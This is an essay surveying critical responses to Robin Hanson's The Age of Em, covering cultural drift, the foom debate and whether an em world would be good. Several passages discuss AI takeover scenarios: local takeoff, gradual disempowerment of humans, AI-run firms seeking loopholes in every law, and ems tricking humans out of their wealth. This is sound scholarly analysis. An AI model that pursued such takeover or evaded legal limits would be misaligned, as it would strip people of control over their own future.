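Sandberg, who had worked on brain emulation with Bostrom, predicted in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the book would become a classic, mainly because it gives readers so much to disagree with. He thought Hanson had done too little to show that ems are feasible, so the book could look like an exercise in working out the consequences of an outrageous assumption. But he considered the economic core fairly robust, since an economy that can turn capital almost directly into skilled labour would grow radically, whether it used ems or some other software. He worried that Hanson had stopped too early, because the em era might quickly give way to the Ascended Economy, and he connected this with Bostrom's fear of futures in which whatever gives humanity its value disappears. He also suggested asking which small changes to Hanson's assumptions would alter the outcome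 most, such as what it would take to make em lives precious. Hanson himself says spurs would be rarer if more jobs built on the previous day's work.

McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor was mostly favourable. He most doubted the assumptions that human-level intelligence would be hard to understand and that ems would therefore spend many subjective centuries without either AI or drastic redesign. Hanson allows that tweaks might at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish, but expects this to change little. McCluskey found Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but thought they would convince few sceptics. If smarter ems could help to control the risks of superintelligent software, even a modest chance of success might matter a lot, and McCluskey noted that Hanson doesn't say what to do about modest chances of huge risks. He also disputed a passage on whether ems would deserve charity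 more than people living today. Most ems in the scenario seemed to him too comfortable for that, but he gave more weight to the idea that a donation could create more happy lives among ems than among today's poor. This idea applies the total view to giving, and it has the same weaknesses as the total-view argument about the em world as a whole.

*Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), an opinion piece that the Future of Life Institute published without necessarily endorsing, says that debates over details had crowded out the question of whether people want this future. The book reminded the reviewer of *Brave New World*, much of which has since become ordinary, including mass consumerism, drugs for happiness and freer attitudes to sex. Most people today would still choose the present over the 1930s, so the reviewer expected attitudes to ems to shift similarly. The comparison assumes that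 the people whose attitudes shift are the ones who live through the change. The review describes humans choosing to switch to em life because it is cheaper, but in Hanson's scenario copies of only about a thousand scanned people could fill the economy. Most humans would have no such choice, and the new attitudes would mostly belong to copies of the few who volunteered.

Baum (2017) questioned Hanson's advocacy at the greatest length, in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in the journal Futures. Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, welcomed the use of social science in a field dominated by physicists, computer scientists and philosophers, and called the book by far the most detailed description of an em world. He found some of the evidence strained, such as a news article about Amazon's data centres that Hanson uses to support a claim about the benefits of large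 em cities. Baum also suspected that Hanson's hopes for a more efficient society today had shaped his picture of ems. He quoted the book's proposal to subsidise technologies that would "speed the arrival of this transition", along with measures to make it smoother and more equal, and called this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". The proposal gives some support to Caplan's charge that Hanson was doing more than describing.

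Baum's main reason for alarm was the fate of humans. The book says that humans who own part of the em economy could stay wealthy while everyone else is likely to starve. Baum thought even this too optimistic, because ems so much smarter than humans, and so driven by profit, could surely trick, threaten or entice them into giving up their wealth. Hanson argues that ems would respect human property because they depend on the same laws, which is a better answer to threats than to tricks. A bad investment can be legal, and an em salesman running at a thousand times human speed could spend a subjective year preparing a pitch overnight. Humans could afford to hire em advisers, but they would have to judge which ones to trust.

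## Hanson and his critics on changing values, 2018 to 2026

Hanson came to see the horror at *The Age of Em* as typical of how people react to any detailed forecast. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he wrote that most people feel vaguely optimistic about the future until someone plausibly describes a distant one, citing his own book as an example. They usually escape the discomfort by calling such futures science fiction, but ChatGPT made this harder because people could suddenly picture a world in which AIs like it filled many important roles.

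Hanson had earlier seen less urgency about AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually wait to work on a problem until it appears in some substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start earlier has to argue that the case is an exception. By 2023 many people thought the problem had appeared, and some wanted to pause AI development. Hanson replied that they mostly feared something much older than AI.

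### Descendants who were never going to agree

In 2023 Hanson argued that people's descendants will soon have very different values. Anthropologists have shown that humans are very plastic culturally, and over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. Hanson expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. He thinks many people will therefore live to see their descendants' values diverge from their own, and will find themselves in conflict with descendants more powerful than they are. "Our default future was never going to be aligned", he writes, meaning that it was never going to do what people today would want.

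If the economy now doubles every twenty years, a fiftyfold speed-up would make it double every five months. If culture sped up by the same factor, it would change as much in a decade as it would in about five centuries at today's rate.

Hanson thinks the foom scenario is close to this default. He says the differences are that the descendants are made of "metal and math", the change is implausibly fast, and a single AI is less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. Even in the default case, he says, it is "far from assured" that older minds could retire on their investments.

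Someone who accepts all this could stop fearing AI, or could start fearing the default future as well. Hanson defends the first response by arguing that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, so progress depended partly on their ignorance. He worries that if people see the future clearly, they will block one change after another until progress stops. But this argument doesn't help identify which past changes people would have been right to block.

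Many of his readers said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because the humans would still share much more of what people value. Hanson answered that they couldn't explain much about why. One explanation is in The Age of Em, where ems keep human wants because they are copies of human brains. An AI not copied from a brain does not get human wants this way, though it may learn a great deal from human writing.

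One reader thought that "all humans die" was an important difference between the two scenarios. In a note added to the post, Hanson says that anyone who thinks AIs are much less aligned than human descendants must also think that those descendants, even after cultural change speeds up greatly, would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. He asks readers how sure they are of that. They have some reason to be fairly sure, since children who reject their parents' values very rarely kill them. But those children grew up with their parents, and culture has never changed as quickly as Hanson expects.

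### Rivals or children

Hanson went further in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He thinks evolution made people wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, and that AI wrongly sets off this instinct. He argues that AIs are "literally our descendants", so fighting them for being strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

Some critics replied that AIs have no human DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answered that he was using "descendants" as general Darwinian theory does, to mean the similar things that something causes to exist in the future, which tend to cause more like themselves. He argues that human evolution has long been mostly cultural, so people who pick up someone's habits are that person's descendants too. The definition even covers pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles, though that lineage soon ends. He says the descendants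 most worth indulging inherit more of your features, need your support most, do least harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do well by these criteria.

Since even pebbles can be descendants, calling AIs descendants gives little reason to indulge them, and the case for doing so depends on Hanson's list of criteria. An AI that killed or dispossessed people would do badly by those criteria, because human children are descendants too. So the case depends on how likely AIs are to harm humans, which is what Hanson and the people he criticises disagree about.

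The appeal to evolution is weaker. Couples who choose to have one child also make a mistake by the standard of natural selection, and few of them think they should care. A reader of the post pointed out that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants. They are attached to particular people and to humanity in general.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), part of a series of essays on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the charge that people who worry about AI risk treat AIs as an alien "other". He reads Hanson as a critic especially alert to how the wish for control can go wrong. On Yudkowsky's account, both humans and AIs want control over the universe. Carlsmith notes that civilisation has learned to be wary of people with such ambitions, and he thinks this wariness should be taken seriously. He finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible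 but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

Yudkowsky holds that human values are fragile, so a very powerful agent that got them slightly wrong would create a future worth almost nothing to humans. Carlsmith observes in his next essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, that the same reasoning applies between one human and another. If small differences in values matter enormously when someone with great power acts on them, each person should expect little from a future that anybody else controls.

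This supports Hanson's claim that human descendants would be unaligned too, but Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying about AI. In a later essay in the series, he stresses that people with different values mostly live together through tolerance and respect for each other's boundaries, which a comparison of their values leaves out. That is close to Hanson's old preference for law over values. They still disagree about whether AIs much more powerful than humans would have any reason to follow such norms. Hanson argued his side again in September 2026, in the post *Don't Other AIs*.

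### The drift Hanson does fear

Hanson became alarmed about changes in his own society's values while he was telling others not to fear their descendants' values. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary, he told the audience at Manifest in 2024 that there was "going to be hell to pay". In a passage reprinted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he describes loving his culture deeply, coming to see it as broken, and feeling "betrayed and adrift".

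Hanson starts his theory with animal species. He says in *Our Eight Great Contests* that competition between species has mattered more than competition within them, because some features can't easily vary inside a species. He thinks cultures work the same way. A village whose norms led to famine or defeat disappeared, and villages with better norms took its land. But large farming empires kept falling, in cycles of about 300 years, apparently often because their norms decayed from within. He takes this as a sign that selection works poorly inside a very large culture.

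The newest short version of Hanson's argument is *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from 4 October 2026. Hanson writes that cultural evolution needs variation, selection and a reasonably stable environment. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent war, disease and famine, and the economy took about a thousand years to double. Those cultures have since merged into a few world cultures that are so rich, healthy and peaceful that they almost never die, and the economy now doubles every twenty years.

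Whether a feature of a culture drifts depends on the smallest scale at which it can vary. A firm can try a new way of paying its staff, and if the idea is bad the firm loses money or closes. But a family can't easily try out a new view of what a decent life requires, because cultures punish moral deviants. So business methods still evolve, while basic values change with little to correct them. Hanson advises changing "hows" and not "whys", and he complains that modern societies do the opposite and celebrate the activists who change values most.

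His clearest example of decay is fertility. He says that births worldwide peaked in 2016, that population will start to fall in about thirty years, and that innovation will then come to a halt. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, double in number every twenty years, as he says Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire. At that rate, a thousand people would become about 33 million in three centuries. The Hutterites had the same role in his 1994 essay. He used to treat low birth rates as a passing oddity, but he now thinks they may bring down a civilisation.

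Hanson is sure that such subcultures could take over, but the consequences are less certain. The predicted fall in innovation, for instance, depends on people still doing the research. "Adaptive" is also a narrow standard, since a maladaptive value needn't be a mistake. A reader of one of his posts objected that peasant cultures can't have been adaptive, since modern culture replaced them. Hanson could reply that a species may be well adapted until its environment changes, and that modern culture wins converts but its members have too few children to replace themselves.

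### Whether the two positions fit

Hanson tells people to indulge strange descendants but also says that his own culture's values are decaying, which seems contradictory. He addresses this fairly directly in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he writes that he has become a bit more optimistic about drift, provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before civilisation falls. He argues that capitalism "can plausibly drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end cultural drift", and that people seem more willing to let capitalism run the lives of AIs than their own.

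He says much the same in *AI is Acceleration* (2026). Capitalism transformed work, but people spent their new wealth on keeping it out of love, friendship, parenting and government, and he thinks those parts of life have drifted. He expects them to become adaptive again eventually, probably under tighter control by large firms, and "strong selection pressures for subsistence wage AIs (or ems)" could bring this about sooner. So he worries less about the values of ems and AIs than about the values around him, largely because he expects competition to keep the former adaptive, though he doesn't ask for present values to survive unchanged in either case.

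He thinks people could spoil this by loving AIs so much that they give them rights that protect them from the market, like those humans have. People could also hate AIs so much that they force them to copy human culture, which would stop better-adapted cultures from evolving. He hopes people will see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

His three conditions also allow a rough test of the em world, which he expects to be free of drift.

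| | Farming villages | The world today | Em economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing units | Hundreds of thousands of village cultures | A few world cultures | About 1,000 main clans, and many firms |
| What removes failures | War, famine, disease | Very little | Losing work to cheaper rivals |
| Time for the economy to double, as people live it | About 1,000 years | About 20 years | About 80 years |

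The last figure follows from the speed of ems. A month is about 80 subjective years for an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human. Measured in subjective years, the em economy is therefore about four times as stable as today's, but still far less stable than the farming world's. Selection among clans and firms would be fierce.

The condition of variation may not be met, because competition between clans can select only among norms that differ from clan to clan. A whole region might share a norm about whether a spur's end counts as a death, or whether ems must respect human property, and by Hanson's own rule such norms could drift. He could reply that regions also compete, and that a region with worse norms would soon fall far behind. But the whole em era may last only a year or two, which may be too short for competition between regions to correct the drift.

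Hanson also wants people to steer culture on purpose. *The End Of Culture* sets out a plan to learn how cultures can be managed, adopt more competent forms of government, and persuade people to value adaptation. He suggests a betting market on how well a small group will thrive in the distant future. The group would reward its leaders if the estimate rises and fire them if it falls. Since getting people to value adaptation may be too hard, he suggests that large groups could aim instead for a goal that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space. On 26 October 2026, in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, he compared himself with earlier writers who wanted to evolve cultures deliberately. He thought none of them had explained how to stop leaders from pretending to do this while serving themselves.

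This complicates his objection to controlling AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, he warns that people could keep AIs from changing their priorities only by acquiring "unprecedented powers over descendants". A government that successfully steered the culture of whole nations would also have a good deal of power over its descendants. People who want aligned AI want to preserve what humans now care about, whereas Hanson wants whatever will last, though he isn't indifferent to which values survive. He says that anyone who wants democracy, gender equality or open inquiry to survive will have to mix them into an adaptive culture.

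### Adaptive for whom

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also thought that Hanson was confusing different kinds of adaptiveness. An AI is adaptive in a market if it makes money for its owner and so gets copied, but that doesn't mean it helps human culture last, and the capitalist societies that Hanson wants to rely on already have very low birth rates.

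Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar worry, though they do not reply to Hanson. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human workers, citizens and audiences, and that this need disappears as AI replaces people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens. Firms that gain from replacing people can use their money to change laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Decision-makers who resist lose out to those who don't, so humans might permanently lose their influence even if no AI plans to take it.

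This is the kind of slow takeover that Hanson's 2023 post calls the default, and both sides agree that it doesn't require foom. They disagree about the remedy. Hanson would let competition shape AI cultures, while Kulveit and colleagues think competition is what takes control away from people. Their argument also counts against his hope that shared laws would protect retired humans, because people would have less and less say in those laws. Hanson can answer that people who own capital would keep some influence, but that doesn't help people who own none.

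Another question is whether competition rewards anything worth having. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, looks for the hardest version of this problem, in which good values have inherent disadvantages against rivals such as "locust-like" value systems. A group that cares about little except spreading can devote nearly all its resources to that, while one that cares about its members' lives has to use some of its resources on them.

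Hanson gave a partial reply in his 1994 essay, where he argued that ems who copied themselves wildly would lose to lineages that invested well. Careful investors win in a market with secure property, but if a resource belongs to whoever reaches it first, as unclaimed space might, speed could matter more than care. So whether Hanson can trust competition depends partly on whether people settle who owns such resources before anyone reaches them.

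### A contented world that falls far short

A rich, peaceful and content em world might still be a great loss, according to the philosopher William MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. MacAskill separates the chance that civilisation survives from how good the future is if it does. In one of his examples, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and achieves 10% of its possible value if it does. The expected loss from extinction is then 2% of the best possible value, because there is a 20% chance of losing a future worth 10%. The expected loss from the shortfall if civilisation survives is 72%, or 36 times as much.

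The 10% is an assumption, and the argument for a figure near it is that a near-best future is a narrow target. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine what most people would call a utopia, with a hundred billion happy and free people, hardly any suffering and no war. It could still miss most of the value available. Its people might treat digital minds badly, or leave unused almost all the resources of space, which could have supported many more good lives. If value depends on many factors that multiply together, a moderate failure on each is enough to lose most of it. Ten factors at 80% each would leave about 11% of the total.

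The em world looks vulnerable to this. Suppose some possible kind of mind would get a hundred times as much welfare from the same hardware as a hard-working em does. On the total view, an economy that filled its computers with ems would achieve 1% of the welfare it could, even if every em was glad to be alive. Employers choose ems for output, so the em world would end up with the minds that get the most welfare only by luck. When Hanson scored outcomes for Caplan, he rated the em world much more favorably, giving 5 to reaching the em stage and 10 to paradise.

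This gap is so large because of the total view. Someone who thinks that value levels off once there are enough good and varied lives may judge the em world quite close to the best, or may rate it lower because its lives are too alike. Hanson's view of cultures suggests a different reply, that it hardly matters how good a future would be if no lasting culture could produce it. But MacAskill also argues that advanced AI could let people enforce institutions almost indefinitely. If he is right, a future could last without winning a competition every generation. This would also let whoever built the institutions lock in bad values, which is the kind of power over descendants that Hanson warns about.

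### How the premise about AI has fared

The Age of Em assumes that AI software will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. This can't be tested until ems exist, but brain emulation researchers have yet to produce a validated model of a worm, so the assumption now holds only if AI stalls for a long time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

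Success on such tasks doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, grants that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Scott Alexander is more impressed by AI's progress. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that more than ten further years will pass before it is actually doing even half of them. Either way, the first ems would probably enter a market where software already did much of the work they were meant to do.

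Hanson wrote in February 2026 that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social effects of AI. He now applies his forecast of Malthusian wages to AIs as well as ems, and still advises people to insure against losing their jobs.

Hanson's theory of selection by copying applies as well to AIs as to ems. His account of em values mostly doesn't carry over, because it relies on evidence about humans, and a program that never had a human brain needn't resemble them. It is also less certain that such a program would be conscious. Hanson says in *AI is Acceleration* that there is almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, and that the risk of losing consciousness grows as people change their bodies and technology. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons covers ems, but it doesn't show that software not copied from a brain would be conscious. The claim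 that most workers in an AI economy would find their lives worth living is therefore much harder to support.

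## What the split over the em world shows about the foom dispute

If fear of AI is mostly an old fear of the future, as Hanson wrote in 2023, then many people who warn about foom would stay worried even if he convinced them it wouldn't happen, because they would still dislike a future run by creatures who don't share their values. People's reactions to the em world are one way to check this.

In Hanson's scenario, no single system overtakes the rest of the world, because many firms, clans and cities compete. The minds that take over the economy begin as human minds. Humans who own property keep it, at least in his main forecast, because ems depend on the same laws. In the foom that Yudkowsky fears, an AI that never had a human mind wins, and nobody can make it obey the law. So anyone who accepts all of Hanson's conditions and still rejects the em world must object to something other than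 foom.

For example, two hypothetical readers might both rate the present 7 out of 10 and a foom 1. If one rates the em world 6 and the other rates it 2, then replacing the foom with the em world would remove most of what the first fears about the future but little of what the second fears.

Every critic's position comes down to whether a local takeoff (foom) is likely, whether the forecast is right if ems come first, and whether the em world would be good. Hanson separated some of these questions himself when he called the scenario's likelihood and its worth, the two points on which Alexander disagreed with him, "auxiliary topics" outside the book's main subject.

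### The comic book plot

Hanson argues against foom in a short, dense passage of his book, which *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints at length. He defines a local explosion as one in which a small team, with resources that are tiny by world standards, finds a big improvement in the design of its one AI system, which quickly leads to several more. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world put together at innovating or stealing, and takes over within days to months. Hanson also expects explosive growth, with the em economy doubling every month, but he expects the whole economy to share in it.

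He writes that the local version looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", with a lone genius, a hidden laboratory and super-weapons. He then gives fifteen arguments against it, several of them about AI research. He says that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to how well they worked in sixty years, that new designs were becoming rarer, and that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms.

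Hanson also thinks that brains resemble cities or economies, in which having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan, and that many separate modules contribute to each mental task. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and humans seem to have pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture. He argues that society doesn't vastly underfund research, that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that intelligence isn't vastly more useful in research than in other work.

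All fifteen are claims of fact. None depends on whether an AI's values would be good, or on how much people should mind if their descendants think differently. A reader could accept or reject all of them, whether they hate the em world or would love to be an em.

The support for Hanson's claims was uneven. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cites don't back such strong assertions. Muehlhauser agreed, although he calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of foom.

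Another reader, the writer J Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right about foom but that his premise that ems would arrive before AI was very shaky. Hall compared AI to aviation, which attracted almost no money until the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris convinced people that aeroplanes worked. Money and talent then produced results, which attracted more money. In 2016 he thought something similar was starting to happen in AI.

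### Alexander's case that AI comes first

The "comic book" remark offended Alexander a little. In his Slate Star Codex review, he noted that foom was the only idea the book rejects as too weird. He argued that, without the words "genius" and "supervillain", the scenario is that some group, perhaps at Google or a university, builds an AI smart enough to edit its own source code, and its intelligence then grows very fast. He found this no weirder than a civilisation changing from human to em in a year or two.

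Alexander's more important complaint was about which technology would come first. Hanson admits that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, sooner than the century or so he allows for ems. But he trusted his own informal conversations with experts more, and these had led him to expect AI to take centuries. Alexander pointed out that Hanson did not scrutinize forecasts about ems in the same way. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning would be ready, and had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists.

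Hanson's estimate of centuries also assumes that AI research continues at the same pace. Alexander expected a bigger economy, better tools and more investment to speed it up. Hanson replied that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander found that the paper Hanson cited was about government funding and crop productivity.

How long AI takes depends heavily on the assumed pace. If AI covers 5% of the distance in the next twenty years and never speeds up, it needs 400 years. If it covers twice as much in each twenty-year period as in the one before, it needs about 86 years, or about 68 if it covers 10% in the first period, the upper end of what Hanson's experts reported. Either of the faster figures would put AI ahead of ems on Hanson's schedule.

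Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the living thing that does the same job. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. Hanson can reply that an emulator copies a brain without understanding it, but Alexander thought that even this was very hard. Attempts to simulate a roundworm had mostly failed, and a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become notorious, while AI could already beat chess grandmasters.

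Ten years later, AI is far ahead of brain emulation, so Alexander has been right so far about which would come first. But he could still be wrong about foom, because AI could arrive first and spread gradually through the whole economy, as Hall expected.

Alexander also turned the charge of comic-book thinking against Hanson. In Star Wars, a civilisation with starships still uses human pilots because stories need characters that people can relate to. He suspected that Hanson's ems fall in love and take holidays for the same reason. Hanson's method may be a better explanation. He forecasts by applying the sciences of human behaviour, which he could only do in such detail for minds that behave like human ones.

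### Where six people stand

In 2013, when the e-book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's foom debate came out, Caplan wrote at Econlib that if superintelligence arrived, it would do so gradually and in many places. He doubted that it would arrive at all, because clever adults don't make themselves cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, and because processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. A reader replied that a machine could rewrite its own code, while people can't rewrite their own brains, and that a process can level off far beyond human ability. In 2016, also at Econlib, Caplan hoped that the age of em would come, though he called it "astronomically unlikely".

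Bostrom described a similar economy in *Superintelligence*, two years before Hanson's book. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on the book, he expected many short-lived copies and selection for people who like work. He left open whether the copies would be happy, which depends partly on whether happiness helps people work hard. He also thought that humans might end up poor, which the post's writer considered unlikely if the humans had investments. *The Age of Em* cites Bostrom's book for the idea of a local explosion.

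Yudkowsky commented on the em economy under a short assessment at Econlib (2016), in which Caplan wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month. Yudkowsky asked what bottleneck could survive any amount of technological progress, and what Caplan knew about molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) that its theorist Eric Drexler did not. His view on growth was therefore closer to Hanson's than Caplan's was, although he defended only yearly doubling.

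Yudkowsky didn't say whether he would welcome the em world, and his other opinions could support either answer. In 2008 he counted ems as part of the human family. But he also thinks small differences in values can ruin a future, and em culture would have a thousand subjective years or more to change.

| | Is a local takeoff likely? | Is the forecast right if ems come first? | Would the em world be good? | Where they say so |
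|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Quite unlikely | Yes, in outline | Fairly good: 5 out of 10, against 2 for a future without AI | Hanson's chapter summaries, and his scores for Caplan |
| Alexander | Yes | Mostly, but employers would make ems much less human | No, or neutral at best | Slate Star Codex |
| Caplan | No | Mostly not: ems would be docile and growth slower | Yes for humans, if ems are docile | Econlib, 2013 and 2016 |
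| Poole | Unknown | Doubts much of it | No | The Guardian, quoted at Overcoming Bias |
| Bostrom | Hanson cites him for the idea | No verdict on Hanson's version | Unclear: he fears a later world with nobody conscious in it | *Superintelligence* |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Fast growth is possible, but humans would soon lose control | Unknown | The 2008 debate, and a comment at Econlib |

Only Hanson, Alexander and Caplan have answered all three questions. Hanson and Alexander fit the idea that people who dislike the em world also expect foom. Caplan doesn't, because he agrees with Hanson about foom but is much less tolerant of change. He would welcome ems only as servants and thinks losing all biological humans would be the worst thing that ever happened.

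### Objections that remain without a takeoff

Alexander's writing is the best evidence that someone can reject a future for reasons unrelated to foom. In Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), he considered a future in which billions or trillions of digital agents compete near subsistence. He wrote that he tended to think Hanson was crazy for finding this not so bad, and that the two had argued about it. He was fairly sure that harsh competition among agents who could edit minds would remove everything that wasn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. He thought that an agent that sometimes acted on principle against its own interests would die out.

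His one faint hope was that such an economy might become so regular that it resembled a new kind of physics, in which patterns could copy themselves and eventually evolve minds. He thought a single ruling power was more likely than any of this. But his objection to the crowded world didn't depend on a sudden takeover, because no takeover happens in that world.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a sequel to his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander predicted that superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab". He then asked what would happen if Hanson were right that AI is hard, growth is fast and no explosion is near, but human-like ems did little of the work. In that scenario, robots would staff companies managed and owned by algorithms.

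He thought these companies would mostly serve humans, who would remain the final customers and ultimate shareholders. The exceptions would be accidents. For example, a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel could trade with each other forever, and expand across the universe without anyone wanting the steel or the robots.

Alexander expected the first few years of this economy to go fairly well, but he thought the companies would later become as capable as superintelligent AIs and look for loopholes in every law. He thought this might be a better world for AI safety research than the one Yudkowsky feared, because people would see the problem coming. A slow takeoff would give them more time, but they would still have to give the companies good values, which he considered very hard.

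Hanson doesn't claim that people who reject the em world are mistaken. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he tells readers who still want to disown their descendants after studying them closely, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." So by his own account, some of this disagreement is about values.

### Other explanations for the split

People may also be judging different worlds. Alexander condemns a world where employers have drugged ems until they can think only about work, while Hanson defends one where ems have friends and lovers. Caplan explained that two of his criticisms were about different futures. He wrote that living humans would be pleased with the age of em as Hanson describes it, but horrified by the one that would really follow from Hanson's assumptions. The horror in the second case is about ems seizing human property, so Caplan is rejecting one of the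 conditions of the test.

To separate their disagreements about facts from those about values, the critics would all have to judge the same world. Alexander came close to doing this when he asked whether he could defend his own values even against a world of truly happy ems. He also thought that Hanson wasn't sure ems would keep their leisure, and that Hanson wouldn't be much bothered if they lost it. If Alexander read Hanson correctly, settling the facts would reduce their disagreement but not end it.

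The reviewers' reactions are also mostly poor evidence about the foom dispute, because the reviewers wrote none of the posts in the 2008 debate. Poole's disgust at the em world shows that someone can hate a future without foom, but it doesn't help explain why Yudkowsky thinks foom is likely.

Even if most people who dislike the em world did expect foom, one needn't cause the other. An anonymous reader of Caplan's 2016 critique suggested a belief that could produce both. People who think that intelligence is a single algorithm, and that emotions, opinions and quirks are leftovers of evolution, will expect employers to cut these leftovers out of ems. They will also find it natural that whoever first runs the algorithm on a computer could take over the world. Someone who thinks, like Hanson, that a mind is a mass of interdependent parts will doubt both predictions.

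This could create a strong link between the two attitudes. Suppose half of a group believes in the single algorithm. Of these people, 80% expect foom and 80% expect stripped-down ems, and so dislike the em world. In the other half, both figures are 20%. If the two opinions are unrelated within each half, then 68% of the people who expect foom dislike the em world, compared with 32% of those who don't, although neither opinion has influenced the other.

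A reader was puzzled that Caplan expected mindless ems but sided with Hanson on foom. Caplan can hold both views because he expects employers to choose docile people to copy, so he doesn't need to believe that anyone could reduce a mind to only its useful part.

The forecast could also shape the attitude. Someone who expects one AI to win has good reason to care a lot about its goals, because nobody would be left to correct them. Hanson expects many competitors who need shared laws, so he has less reason to care what each of them wants.

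### What is left to settle about takeoff

Alexander and Hanson differ in how much change in values they can tolerate, which partly explains why they would still disagree about the future if they agreed about its speed. This difference doesn't affect how likely foom is, because someone who dreads any change in values may still be right that one AI will pull ahead of the rest.

Critics with opposite worries have attacked Hanson's use of past jumps in growth to predict the speed of the next one. Caplan dismissed it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the trend but questions what rule of inference lets Hanson extend it, and argues for reasoning from causes. For example, to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill all of humanity, one would start with the energy it releases and the economic damage from losing the region.

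A causal forecast of takeoff would need to show how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and how long a leading project could keep its improvements from its rivals. Shulman attempted the first in 2008 but never estimated the crucial term in his equation. Hanson addressed the second by claiming that innovations leak to competitors, but his evidence came from farmers, industrialists and computer tools, not from AI systems that do their own research.
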